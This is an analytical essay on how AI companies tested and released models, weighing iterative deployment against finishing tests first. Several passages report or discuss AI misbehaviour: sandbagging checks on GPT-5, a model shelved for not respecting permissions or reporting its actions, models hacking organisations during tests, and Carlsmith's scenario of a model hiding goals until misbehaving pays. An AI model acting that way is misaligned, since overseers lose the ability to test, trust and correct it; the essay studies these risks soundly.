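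The timing was unfortunate because o3 was close to a threshold. OpenAI's advisory group decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High level in any category, but OpenAI also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that its tests could show only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Missing a test that might raise a model's score somewhat matters more when the model is just below a threshold than when it is far below, because the result could decide its rating.

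In its replies about o3, OpenAI mainly argued that automation could deliver the same information in less time, and it never cited learning from use as a reason. The argument about automation is plausible for tests such as sending a model thousands of forbidden requests and counting the refusals, but less plausible for dangers that testers find by exploring, like the ones that reportedly took testers two months to find in GPT-4.

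### Deep research and GPT-4.1

In two other releases from early 2025, the problem was how the testing was reported, and outsiders knew little about the tests themselves. In February, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, but it published the system card 22 days after the launch, according to TIME.

If the testing was complete, as OpenAI said, the late publication of the deep research system card deprived users only of information. That information was important because it included OpenAI's first statement that its models were on the cusp of helping novices with biological threats. For three weeks, people could use the tool but could not read that warning, and outside experts could not examine the evidence for it.

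OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and told TechCrunch it would not publish one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025) explain in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI gave this reason because its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would block a release. Without a system card, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had exceeded that level.

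This explanation is about which models need a report, and it would also apply to a company that learned nothing from its users. It does not cover deep research either, because OpenAI called that product a frontier model in the system card it published late.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google came closest to saying that it released a model to learn from its use. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports for all major new models more powerful than the current best. Google made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

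On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because it was an "experimental" release. In TIME's account of the interview, Doshi said that Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback from users and improves the model before its production launch. Google would then publish a card describing the safety tests it had already run.

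This was Google's normal practice. In its documentation for software developers, Google wrote that it releases experimental models to gather feedback, and that what it learns "informs how we release models more widely". It also gave two purposes unrelated to safety, getting updates to developers quickly and highlighting the pace of innovation at Google.

Google postponed its safety duty to publish a report on the ground that it was still learning from users. But it always maintained that it had done the tests, and Doshi did not suggest that feedback could replace them.

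The explanation also depended on the release being limited, but by the time Doshi gave the interview, Google had already made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. The company said on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap". Calling a model experimental tells users that it is unfinished but does not reduce the number of people exposed to it.

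Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, noticed that it lacked important results, including those from red teaming. He thought this suggested that Google had not finished its tests before the release and might still not have finished them. He said Google might instead have had the results and decided to hold them back until the model was available to everyone.

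Google's statements fit the second possibility better. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after general release. On 28 April it expanded the card to 17 pages, with details of particular tests. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but nothing it yet considered dangerous. By 9 May, Google (2025) had updated the card to cover the March version by name.

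At least one outside evaluation came too late to affect the release. Google eventually told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, only after 25 March. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the Seoul commitments call for companies to assess a model's risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". That wording is loose enough that the late access is hard to call a clear breach, but the institute's testers and the public had the model at the same time.

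*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its commitments. They wrote that the experimental label did not release Google from its safety obligations. One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the company to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks. Croft's comparison would be fair if Google had skipped these checks, and for more than a month its critics had no way to confirm that it hadn't.

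Meta published a model card of similar length for Llama 4 that year, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without any safety report.

### From GPT-5 to the disputes of 2026

METR was able to examine GPT-5 more deeply than earlier models before OpenAI released it in August 2025, so testing did not shrink with every release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming in tests, and concluded that this was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal whether anything had made the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward".

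In December 2025, journalists asked whether OpenAI had rushed GPT-5.2 after declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. An executive said that the code red had helped but was not why the model came out when it did, and that the company had been building it for many months. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI added that selected customers had been using the model for several weeks. That is a form of staged release, but these customers were helping to test how well the model performed, and good performance is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

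In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and works on long tasks by itself. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. Because testing had not settled the question, OpenAI added safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that these included automated monitoring and a programme that limits the advanced capabilities to trusted users.

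The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought this was not enough, because OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said the High rating required these safeguards, but OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI answered that the framework did not require them in this case, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In July, after OpenAI's models had misbehaved in its own tests, experts again questioned whether the company had properly introduced these safeguards, this time for large-scale internal deployment (Fortune, 2026).

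In 2025, developers in the United States had made only voluntary commitments, but breaking a commitment could later also break the law. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they comply. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

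*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a second possible violation. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. As with deep research, OpenAI may have done the assessments without publishing them. But when a law requires publication, outsiders only need to show that the report is missing, without having to prove that the company skipped a test.

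### How often companies made the strong claim

The table covers the releases for which the company explained a specific gap, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Release | Testing before launch | Missing or late | Company's explanation | Did it cite learning from use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than six months of safety work | (baseline) | It needed the time to understand the model and make it safer | Yes, in addition to testing |
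| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Framework tests in one week; outside red teaming from March | System card about three months after launch; little time to analyse results | The tests were complete; it would allow more time in future | No |
| Deep research, February 2025 | "Rigorous", according to OpenAI | System card 22 days after launch | It had tested the tool before launch | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Internal tests, according to Google | Model card 22 days after launch; UK government access only after release | The release was "experimental" | Yes, as a reason to delay the card |
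| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Unpublished | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" | No |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers, 15 days for METR | Time; probably tests of versions fine-tuned for dangerous tasks | Automation saved time; speed and thoroughness were in balance | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Tests could not settle the cybersecurity rating | Safeguards against misalignment, according to the Midas Project | The framework did not require them | No |

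No company in these cases openly argued that use could replace a test. Microsoft's explanation of the Bing preview in 2023 is still closer to that argument than anything said about these models. Google cited learning from use once, to justify publishing a report later. OpenAI did not use iterative deployment to defend any of its five disputed releases.

It was mostly critics who connected the short tests with iterative deployment. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune during the dispute over Gemini that AI companies tend to release products first and investigate and fix problems later. Her description fits the strong claim well enough, but she was describing a habit she saw in the industry, not an argument Google had made.

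The doctrine may have influenced these releases even though the companies did not cite it. A company accused of skipping tests will prefer to deny it, whatever its managers believe. People who expect to learn from users may also find a one-week evaluation easier to accept, without giving that as the reason. But the public record contains no direct evidence of this influence, and the accounts of GPT-4o point to a simpler explanation, that the company had set the launch date before it had the test results.

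## The case for finishing the tests before a gradual release

Many people who object to compressed testing accept gradual release. They agree that tests miss things and that a company should study how people use its models, but they do not think this justifies skipping a test the company could have run first. Their arguments concern who has to prove what, how society treats other risky products, and whether the public has agreed to take part.

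### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage was closely involved in OpenAI's discussions about how to release GPT-2 and later led the company's policy research. Nolan reports that when OpenAI published its safety principles in March 2025, Brundage praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release.

OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its former belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage replied that none of the caution was based on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared its lessons at each step, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. In his view, OpenAI was now presenting an early example of iterative deployment as a mistake that the practice had corrected.

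OpenAI's writing from 2019 supports him. In its August update on GPT-2, the company discussed misuse and never mentioned AGI. It thought that staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, would probably be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". This settles what OpenAI's motives and methods were, but not whether GPT-2 warranted so much caution. Many academic researchers thought at the time that it didn't, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

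Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was using it to support a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Such a rule is tempting after an uneventful release, because the caution then looks wasted. Mowshowitz points out that nobody in 2019 knew what releasing GPT-2 would do, and that the worries look silly only in hindsight. In his view, developers release in steps to find out whether a model is harmless while they can still turn it off, and OpenAI did that. He is a little too generous, because OpenAI published the weights of each size and could not take them back, so it could only withhold the next size.

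OpenAI's document does not set the burden of proof that Brundage describes, and he said only that it "feels as if" the company was setting one up. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it tries to prepare safeguards against risks that are not yet causing harm. Brundage had good reason to worry about how managers with a launch date would read the passage on GPT-2, but his criticism goes too far as a description of OpenAI's stated policy.

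OpenAI's later conduct also counts against it. By October 2026 the company had shelved its newest model after testing because it doubted the model would follow instructions and stay within its permissions, according to Ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had become better at sustained difficult work but still had weaknesses in respecting permissions and reporting its actions. Those weaknesses fall well short of overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, although by then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

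Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He finds OpenAI's principle of "embracing uncertainty" odd, because a company does not embrace uncertainty by releasing something it seriously doubts is safe. He also thinks OpenAI's reasons are mainly commercial, and that the safety argument happens to support the same choice for now. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* also notes that the company's new view suits its commercial strategy. The safety argument could still be right, but someone other than the company should check it.

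Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a different lesson from the experience. In a 2024 retrospective excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, he warned against policies built on "a very confident risk model" of some unknowable future. In another passage, quoted by Willison (2024), he objected to using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI development because governments rarely give up powers. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged reactor building, as a warning.

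Clark's objection is serious against any demand that developers prove their models harmless, because nobody can test every use and a strict regulator might never approve anything. It is much weaker against the demand that a company finish the tests it chose itself. The company has already decided what evidence it needs, so its critics do not have to rely on a speculative model of the future. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a similarly modest demand, that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in an institution.

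### The comparison with medicines

*Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 article in The Hill by the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, describes an imaginary drug company that knows its drug has safety problems and responds by promising "gradual iterative deployment". Mizrahi wrote that nobody would take this seriously, and he was right that society would not let a drug company learn from its customers in this way. He also called iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", which was unfair to OpenAI, since the company had already published the steps it takes before and after a release. He wanted AI companies to test their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting before selling them to everyone.

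*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous, and it contained a chemical used as antifreeze. Doctors began reporting deaths about a month later, and more than 100 people had died by the time government inspectors recovered the remaining stock. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it added a requirement for clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

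Massengill had finished its tests, but they were the wrong ones. The case supports testing before sale, and it also shows that completing a list of tests does not prove a product is safe.

Today a company studies a drug's dose and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people, usually a few dozen in the first phase, up to several hundred in the second and up to several thousand in the third. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then takes six to ten months to review the results, and it continues to monitor the drug after approving it.

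Medicine is therefore closer to iterative deployment than Mizrahi's example suggests. Each phase of a trial tests the drug in people, and researchers move to a larger group only after looking at the previous results. But a company is not allowed to skip the third phase, sell the drug to everyone and learn from its customers what the trial would have shown.

The FDA makes an exception that resembles the strong claim. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, it can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence that the drug probably helps. For example, it might approve a cancer drug because the drug shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must still run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require the company to start this trial before approval.

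This exception does little to justify releasing a chatbot before its safety tests are finished. The FDA relaxes its requirement for evidence of benefit but still requires safety testing, and it makes the exception for patients who may have no good alternative. Few chatbot users are in that position. The drug company is also legally required to supply the missing evidence, whereas an AI company that promises to learn from use usually sets its own terms.

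Even when the law requires a company to finish testing after release, acting on the results can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

The comparison with medicine fails because a chatbot has no single use to test. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition in particular patients at a particular dose. People ask chatbots to write essays, fix software, interpret medical results and keep them company, and no trial could cover everything they might ask. A developer may also update a model every few weeks, while a drug stays the same after approval. And a chatbot can help its user harm someone else, whereas most drugs mainly endanger the people who take them.

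But some drug tests do not depend on the intended use. A toxicity study shows whether a substance is poisonous and at what dose, whatever disease the company hopes to treat. A developer can similarly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons or break into computers, even if none of its customers wants to do either. The comparison with drugs is therefore a good argument for testing for a short list of severe dangers, but a poor one for demanding that companies prove a chatbot safe and effective in general.

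*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on the regulation of aircraft. A regulator would first authorise the training of any model above a large threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would set the conditions for deploying the model. But *Certified Safe* concedes that it would be hard to list every requirement and find reliable experiments to test them, so approval would not remove the problem that a model has many possible uses.

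Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's. According to Ifeng, Hinton said that a company needs to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA that a drug is safe, and that AI should face at least a comparable requirement. The largest AI companies could afford this far more easily than their smaller rivals, so the requirement could also reduce competition.

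### Consent to an experiment on society

Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, most people affected by a new AI model have not agreed to take part in testing it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune in 2025 that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

Philosophers of technology use the word "experiment" more neutrally. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have used it too little to judge its risks and benefits from experience. A new kind of AI system is experimental in this sense, unlike another bridge of a known design. Even careful prediction leaves surprises, so introducing such a technology amounts to an experiment on society.

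The philosopher Van de Poel is sympathetic to the idea behind iterative deployment. He thinks prediction has limits and people should introduce new technologies gradually, watch the effects and make changes. But he sets out sixteen conditions, adapted from the ethics of research on human subjects, for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable. The first is that people should use every other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests, before introducing the technology into society.

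Van de Poel argues that people should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body should approve it. These protections replace the individual consent that doctors obtain from patients. Engineers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect, and even if they could, requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto something that might benefit millions. Nor can anyone give fully informed consent to risks that nobody yet knows about.

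A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers and is released to hundreds of millions of people at once meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Van de Poel's condition | How the chatbot fares |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable means of learning first | Fails if the company left out tests that it could have run |
| Monitor the effects while protecting privacy | The company can study conversations, but sees little of what people do afterwards |
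| Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment | The company can withdraw the model, though it may lose customers by doing so |
| Contain risks and scale up deliberately | Fails if everyone gets access on the first day |
| Inform the people involved | Depends on a clear and timely safety report |
| Obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body | Fails if the company alone decides |
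| Let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it | Users can complain or leave, but people harmed by someone else's use cannot |

Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on two of these points, scaling up deliberately and informing the people involved.

A defender of gradual release can fairly say that adults who try a chatbot out of curiosity chose to use it, but someone who receives a fraudulent message that a stranger wrote with its help made no such choice. Some users also have little choice. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where employees may find it hard to refuse a tool that their employer has adopted.

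Stopping the experiment may also be hard. Peter Kroes observes in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that experimenters usually control the conditions, so they can stop if the effects are bad. According to *Editors' Overview*, he doubts that "control" keeps its usual meaning when the experiment takes place in society. A company can switch off a chatbot in minutes, but businesses may already rely on it for their work, and switching it off would harm them.

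Another reply is that these conditions are too strict, since few digital products had democratic approval before release. Van de Poel partly allows for this by offering his conditions as a framework for argument and accepting that strong moral reasons can override any of them. But a launch date hardly seems to be such a reason. A company can also finish its own tests by waiting, without the new institutions that democratic approval would require.

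### Testing first, then widening access

People who favor finishing the tests first want developers to decide in advance which tests a model must pass, complete those tests on the version they intend to release, and then give access to a small group. Before each wider release, developers would check the results against criteria they had already stated. They would keep monitoring the model after everyone had access.

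Companies under pressure to launch may cut testing short, so some proposals take part of the decision away from them. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a legal minimum testing period before even a company's own staff could use a new model for ordinary work. The period would begin when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Wang suggests ten days at first, perhaps rising to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to appear. In an emergency, such as an attack by another model, the auditor could allow early use of a particular version.

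A fixed waiting period of ten days would remove much of the incentive to rush, because a company that finished early would still have to wait. It would have helped the testers of GPT-4o, who had a week. But it would not guarantee good tests, and it is far shorter than the two months that testers of GPT-4 reportedly needed to find some of its worrying abilities.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could stop companies from gaining an advantage by testing less, but it would depend on the industry it was meant to check.

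OpenAI's best answer to these arguments is the experience it described in July 2026. Internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from these failures, it behaved more safely in later use. If some tests can be written only after people have used a model, no developer can finish them all beforehand.

That is a strong argument for a stage of limited use, which supporters of staged release want anyway, but it does not justify skipping existing tests. OpenAI was also able to pause the model and repair its safeguards because so few people had access.

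Longer testing has drawbacks besides delay. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, warns that the capacity to check AI systems is not growing as fast as their abilities. Taylor, who heads an AI company and set up the US government's AI testing centre, also notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organisations during tests. Developers therefore need better isolation as well as more time. Still, a model that can break out of a test environment is a poor candidate for public release before testing is finished.

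### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took a version of this approach in April 2026, when it limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

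The wait gave defenders about two months with the new abilities before the public got a model of that class. It also gave Anthropic time to prepare safeguards for people who wanted the model for other things. Anthropic was still restricting access in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, while only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

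The restriction had drawbacks. Organisations outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems, although attackers might target them too. People who wanted help with tasks unrelated to hacking also had to wait. Anthropic chose who would benefit first, which gave a private company influence over whose software became safer. Anthropic also learned less about ordinary use, because security teams use a model differently from students or lonely people.

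A restricted release also makes it harder for outsiders to check the reason for the restriction. A company might exaggerate a danger to advertise its model, as some researchers suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. But Epoch could not establish how much better Mythos was at finding those flaws in practice.

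Anthropic's caution was therefore better founded than OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI had to guess what people might do with a text generator. Critics who think Anthropic waited too long can dispute the measurements rather than rely on the fact that no disaster followed.

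## The case against trial and error where harm cannot be undone

OpenAI and the critics who want it to finish testing before release both assume that people will still be around after a failure to learn from it. Others think the worst AI failures would make this impossible, because if an AI system killed everyone or took control permanently, nobody could use the experience to build a safer one. On this view, trial and error is itself the problem, and completing every planned test would not necessarily solve it.

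### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument goes back at least to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* classified dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from a car theft and a country from a recession, but death is final, and genocide can be final for a whole people. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and final, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

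People learned to cope with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters because these happened many times and the survivors adjusted. Bostrom ruled out this reactive approach for existential risks, describing it as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". That comes close to describing iterative deployment. He wanted people to anticipate new dangers and make the sacrifices needed to prevent them before they first occurred. His list of existential risks included a badly programmed superintelligence.

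Bostrom accepted that some of these precautions would turn out to be unnecessary. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counted the test as an existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the point to AI in 2022. He argued that people must align AI, or give it goals they can safely live with, on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). Yudkowsky accepted that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but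 wrote that once they run more powerful ones, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, raised the objection directly with OpenAI after Altman sent him a draft of the February 2023 essay on AGI. Soares replied that deploying weaker systems first would not help with the problems he expected would have to be solved on the first try, or smooth out the sudden changes he foresaw. He suspected the plan was a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making models more capable. He wrote that researchers could also learn from existing models by studying how they work inside, and that if progress in capabilities stopped that day, there would be many years of such work to catch up on.

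OpenAI published the essay with the proposal still in it. Soares had mostly stated his disagreement without arguing for it, so his comments alone gave Altman little reason to change his mind.

### What the "first critical try" involves

Carlsmith first argues that having only one chance is not alarming in itself, because the likelihood of failure matters just as much. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since a drinker killed by poison cannot learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely.

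People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. Engineers generally manage this by working in similar but less dangerous conditions until they know enough to be confident. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that developers may be unable to do the same.

There are at least three separate reasons to think so, and they affect iterative deployment differently.

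Extinction is permanent, but so are many smaller harms, and people can still learn from those. If a chatbot's bad advice kills someone, the developer can still find out what happened and protect other users. After Massengill's medicine fatally poisoned people in 1937, Congress learned enough to change the law. Permanence makes the harm involved in learning this way more serious, and people other than the developer usually suffer it. Trial and error stops working entirely only when a failure also destroys people's ability to respond to it.

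**Safe behaviour in weak systems does not predict safe behaviour in strong ones.** Yudkowsky expected some problems to appear only at high levels of intelligence, and others to return after developers thought they had fixed them. A stronger system has more options. If a model cannot break into a bank's computers, the developer cannot infer from its behaviour whether it would refrain if it could. A system that can do new things can also cause new kinds of accident, even without bad intentions.

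**A capable system may behave well until it can gain by misbehaving.** Suppose a model has a goal that its developer would remove if anyone noticed it. While the model is weak, cooperating best protects that goal. A million harmless conversations would then give the developer no reason to trust the model more, because a trustworthy model and one waiting for its chance would behave the same way. Carlsmith considers it particularly important that AI systems might work against attempts to discover their motives. He does not assume that they will, and allows that training may not produce models of this kind.

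The last two reasons also count against testing. A model that behaves well whenever misbehaviour would not benefit it can pass a safety test as easily as it can satisfy customers, and testing a weak model tells developers no more about a strong one than deploying the weak model does. People who want developers to finish their tests therefore cannot rely on Yudkowsky's argument alone. Tests are still useful for dangers they can measure, such as how much a model helps with making a biological weapon. To protect against a hidden goal, developers would need some way to inspect the model's inner workings, or safeguards strong enough to hold even if the model were hostile.

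Carlsmith ties the critical try to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which AI has, roughly, if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying. Until then, people are safe because AI is unable to do this, but afterward their safety depends on what it chooses to do. He notes that people won't necessarily know when AI has gained this advantage. But he doesn't think any single system has to gain it, and he wants people to make sure that none does.

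### The economics of irreversible choices

Economists have studied a milder version of the problem since the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a wilderness alone this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot undo the development afterward. If people may soon learn how much the wilderness is worth, waiting has an advantage that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

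Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), which considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are neutral about risk, meaning that they value a gamble at its average outcome. The case for waiting therefore does not depend on an aversion to risk.

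In its guidance on cost–benefit analysis, the OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for what a decision-maker gains from information that arrives during a delay. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. An AI company that delays a release without learning anything does not gain it.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Arrow and Fisher themselves thought an efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity", which is much less strict than a ban.

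### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an AI system yields 1 unit of benefit a month for 120 months, but there is a 10% chance that it is harmful and does 5 units of harm a month instead. The developer can release it now or test it for six months first. These numbers are illustrative, and later months count as much as earlier ones.

| Can the harm be stopped? | What do the tests reveal? | Release now | Test for six months, then decide |
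|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, after one month | Whether the system is harmful | 107.5 | 102.6 |
| No | Whether the system is harmful | 48 | 102.6 |
| No | Nothing | 48 | 45.6 |

If the developer can stop the harm after a month, releasing now gives a 90% chance of gaining 120 and a 10% chance of losing 5, which averages 107.5. Testing avoids the loss but gives up six months of benefits, leaving a 90% chance of gaining 114, an average of 102.6. Release is the better way to learn in this case, because the developer accepts an average loss of 0.5 to find out in one month what the tests would take six months to show.

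If nobody can stop the harm, the harm from a harmful system totals 600 over the ten years. Releasing now is then worth only 48, while testing first is still worth 102.6. Waiting six months, learning nothing and then releasing the system is worth 45.6, because the delay loses part of the benefit.

The tests do not have to be very good to justify waiting. Waiting six months for useless tests is worth 2.4 less than releasing now, while tests that caught every harmful system would add 57 to the value of waiting. Waiting is therefore better than releasing now if the tests catch a little over 4% of harmful systems without rejecting safe ones. A developer that wants to skip a test because it is unreliable would have to show that it is almost worthless.

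Other changes to the numbers also favor release. If the chance of permanent harm is below about 1%, releasing now is better than waiting for even perfect tests, which is Carlsmith's point about the bottle of water. Release is also better if the developer needs several months, up to almost eleven, to stop the harm.

The calculation leaves out how to estimate the 10%, which is the hardest part. A developer who thinks the chance of permanent harm is one in a thousand and a critic who thinks it is one in ten will disagree about the release even if they agree about everything else. The calculation also treats the loss as a number to weigh against ten years of benefits, which is reasonable for a damaged industry but much harder to defend for human extinction.

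### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have since built models of AI adoption that include learning. They disagree about the right speed mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harmed students' learning. In the model, people become more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster, at the same rate however many sectors have adopted it.

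Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman work through a case with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. The disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and would leave half of the sectors using the technology by then unable to stop using it. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the probability that one is coming to about 8%. Every sector would adopt the technology in about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption would take almost 60 years, because misuse would do more damage and a short delay matters less when the future benefits are so large.

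These figures are examples, not forecasts, because nobody knows the true chance of a disaster or how many sectors could switch back. In addition, the model describes how a technology spreads through the economy and does not include companies' decisions about whether to finish a test.

A more robust finding of the model is that private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may even adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Bostrom had similarly argued that markets may provide too little protection against existential risk because everyone benefits from that protection whether or not they pay for it. So even if learning by release were right for society, a company acting in its own interest would probably release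 too fast.

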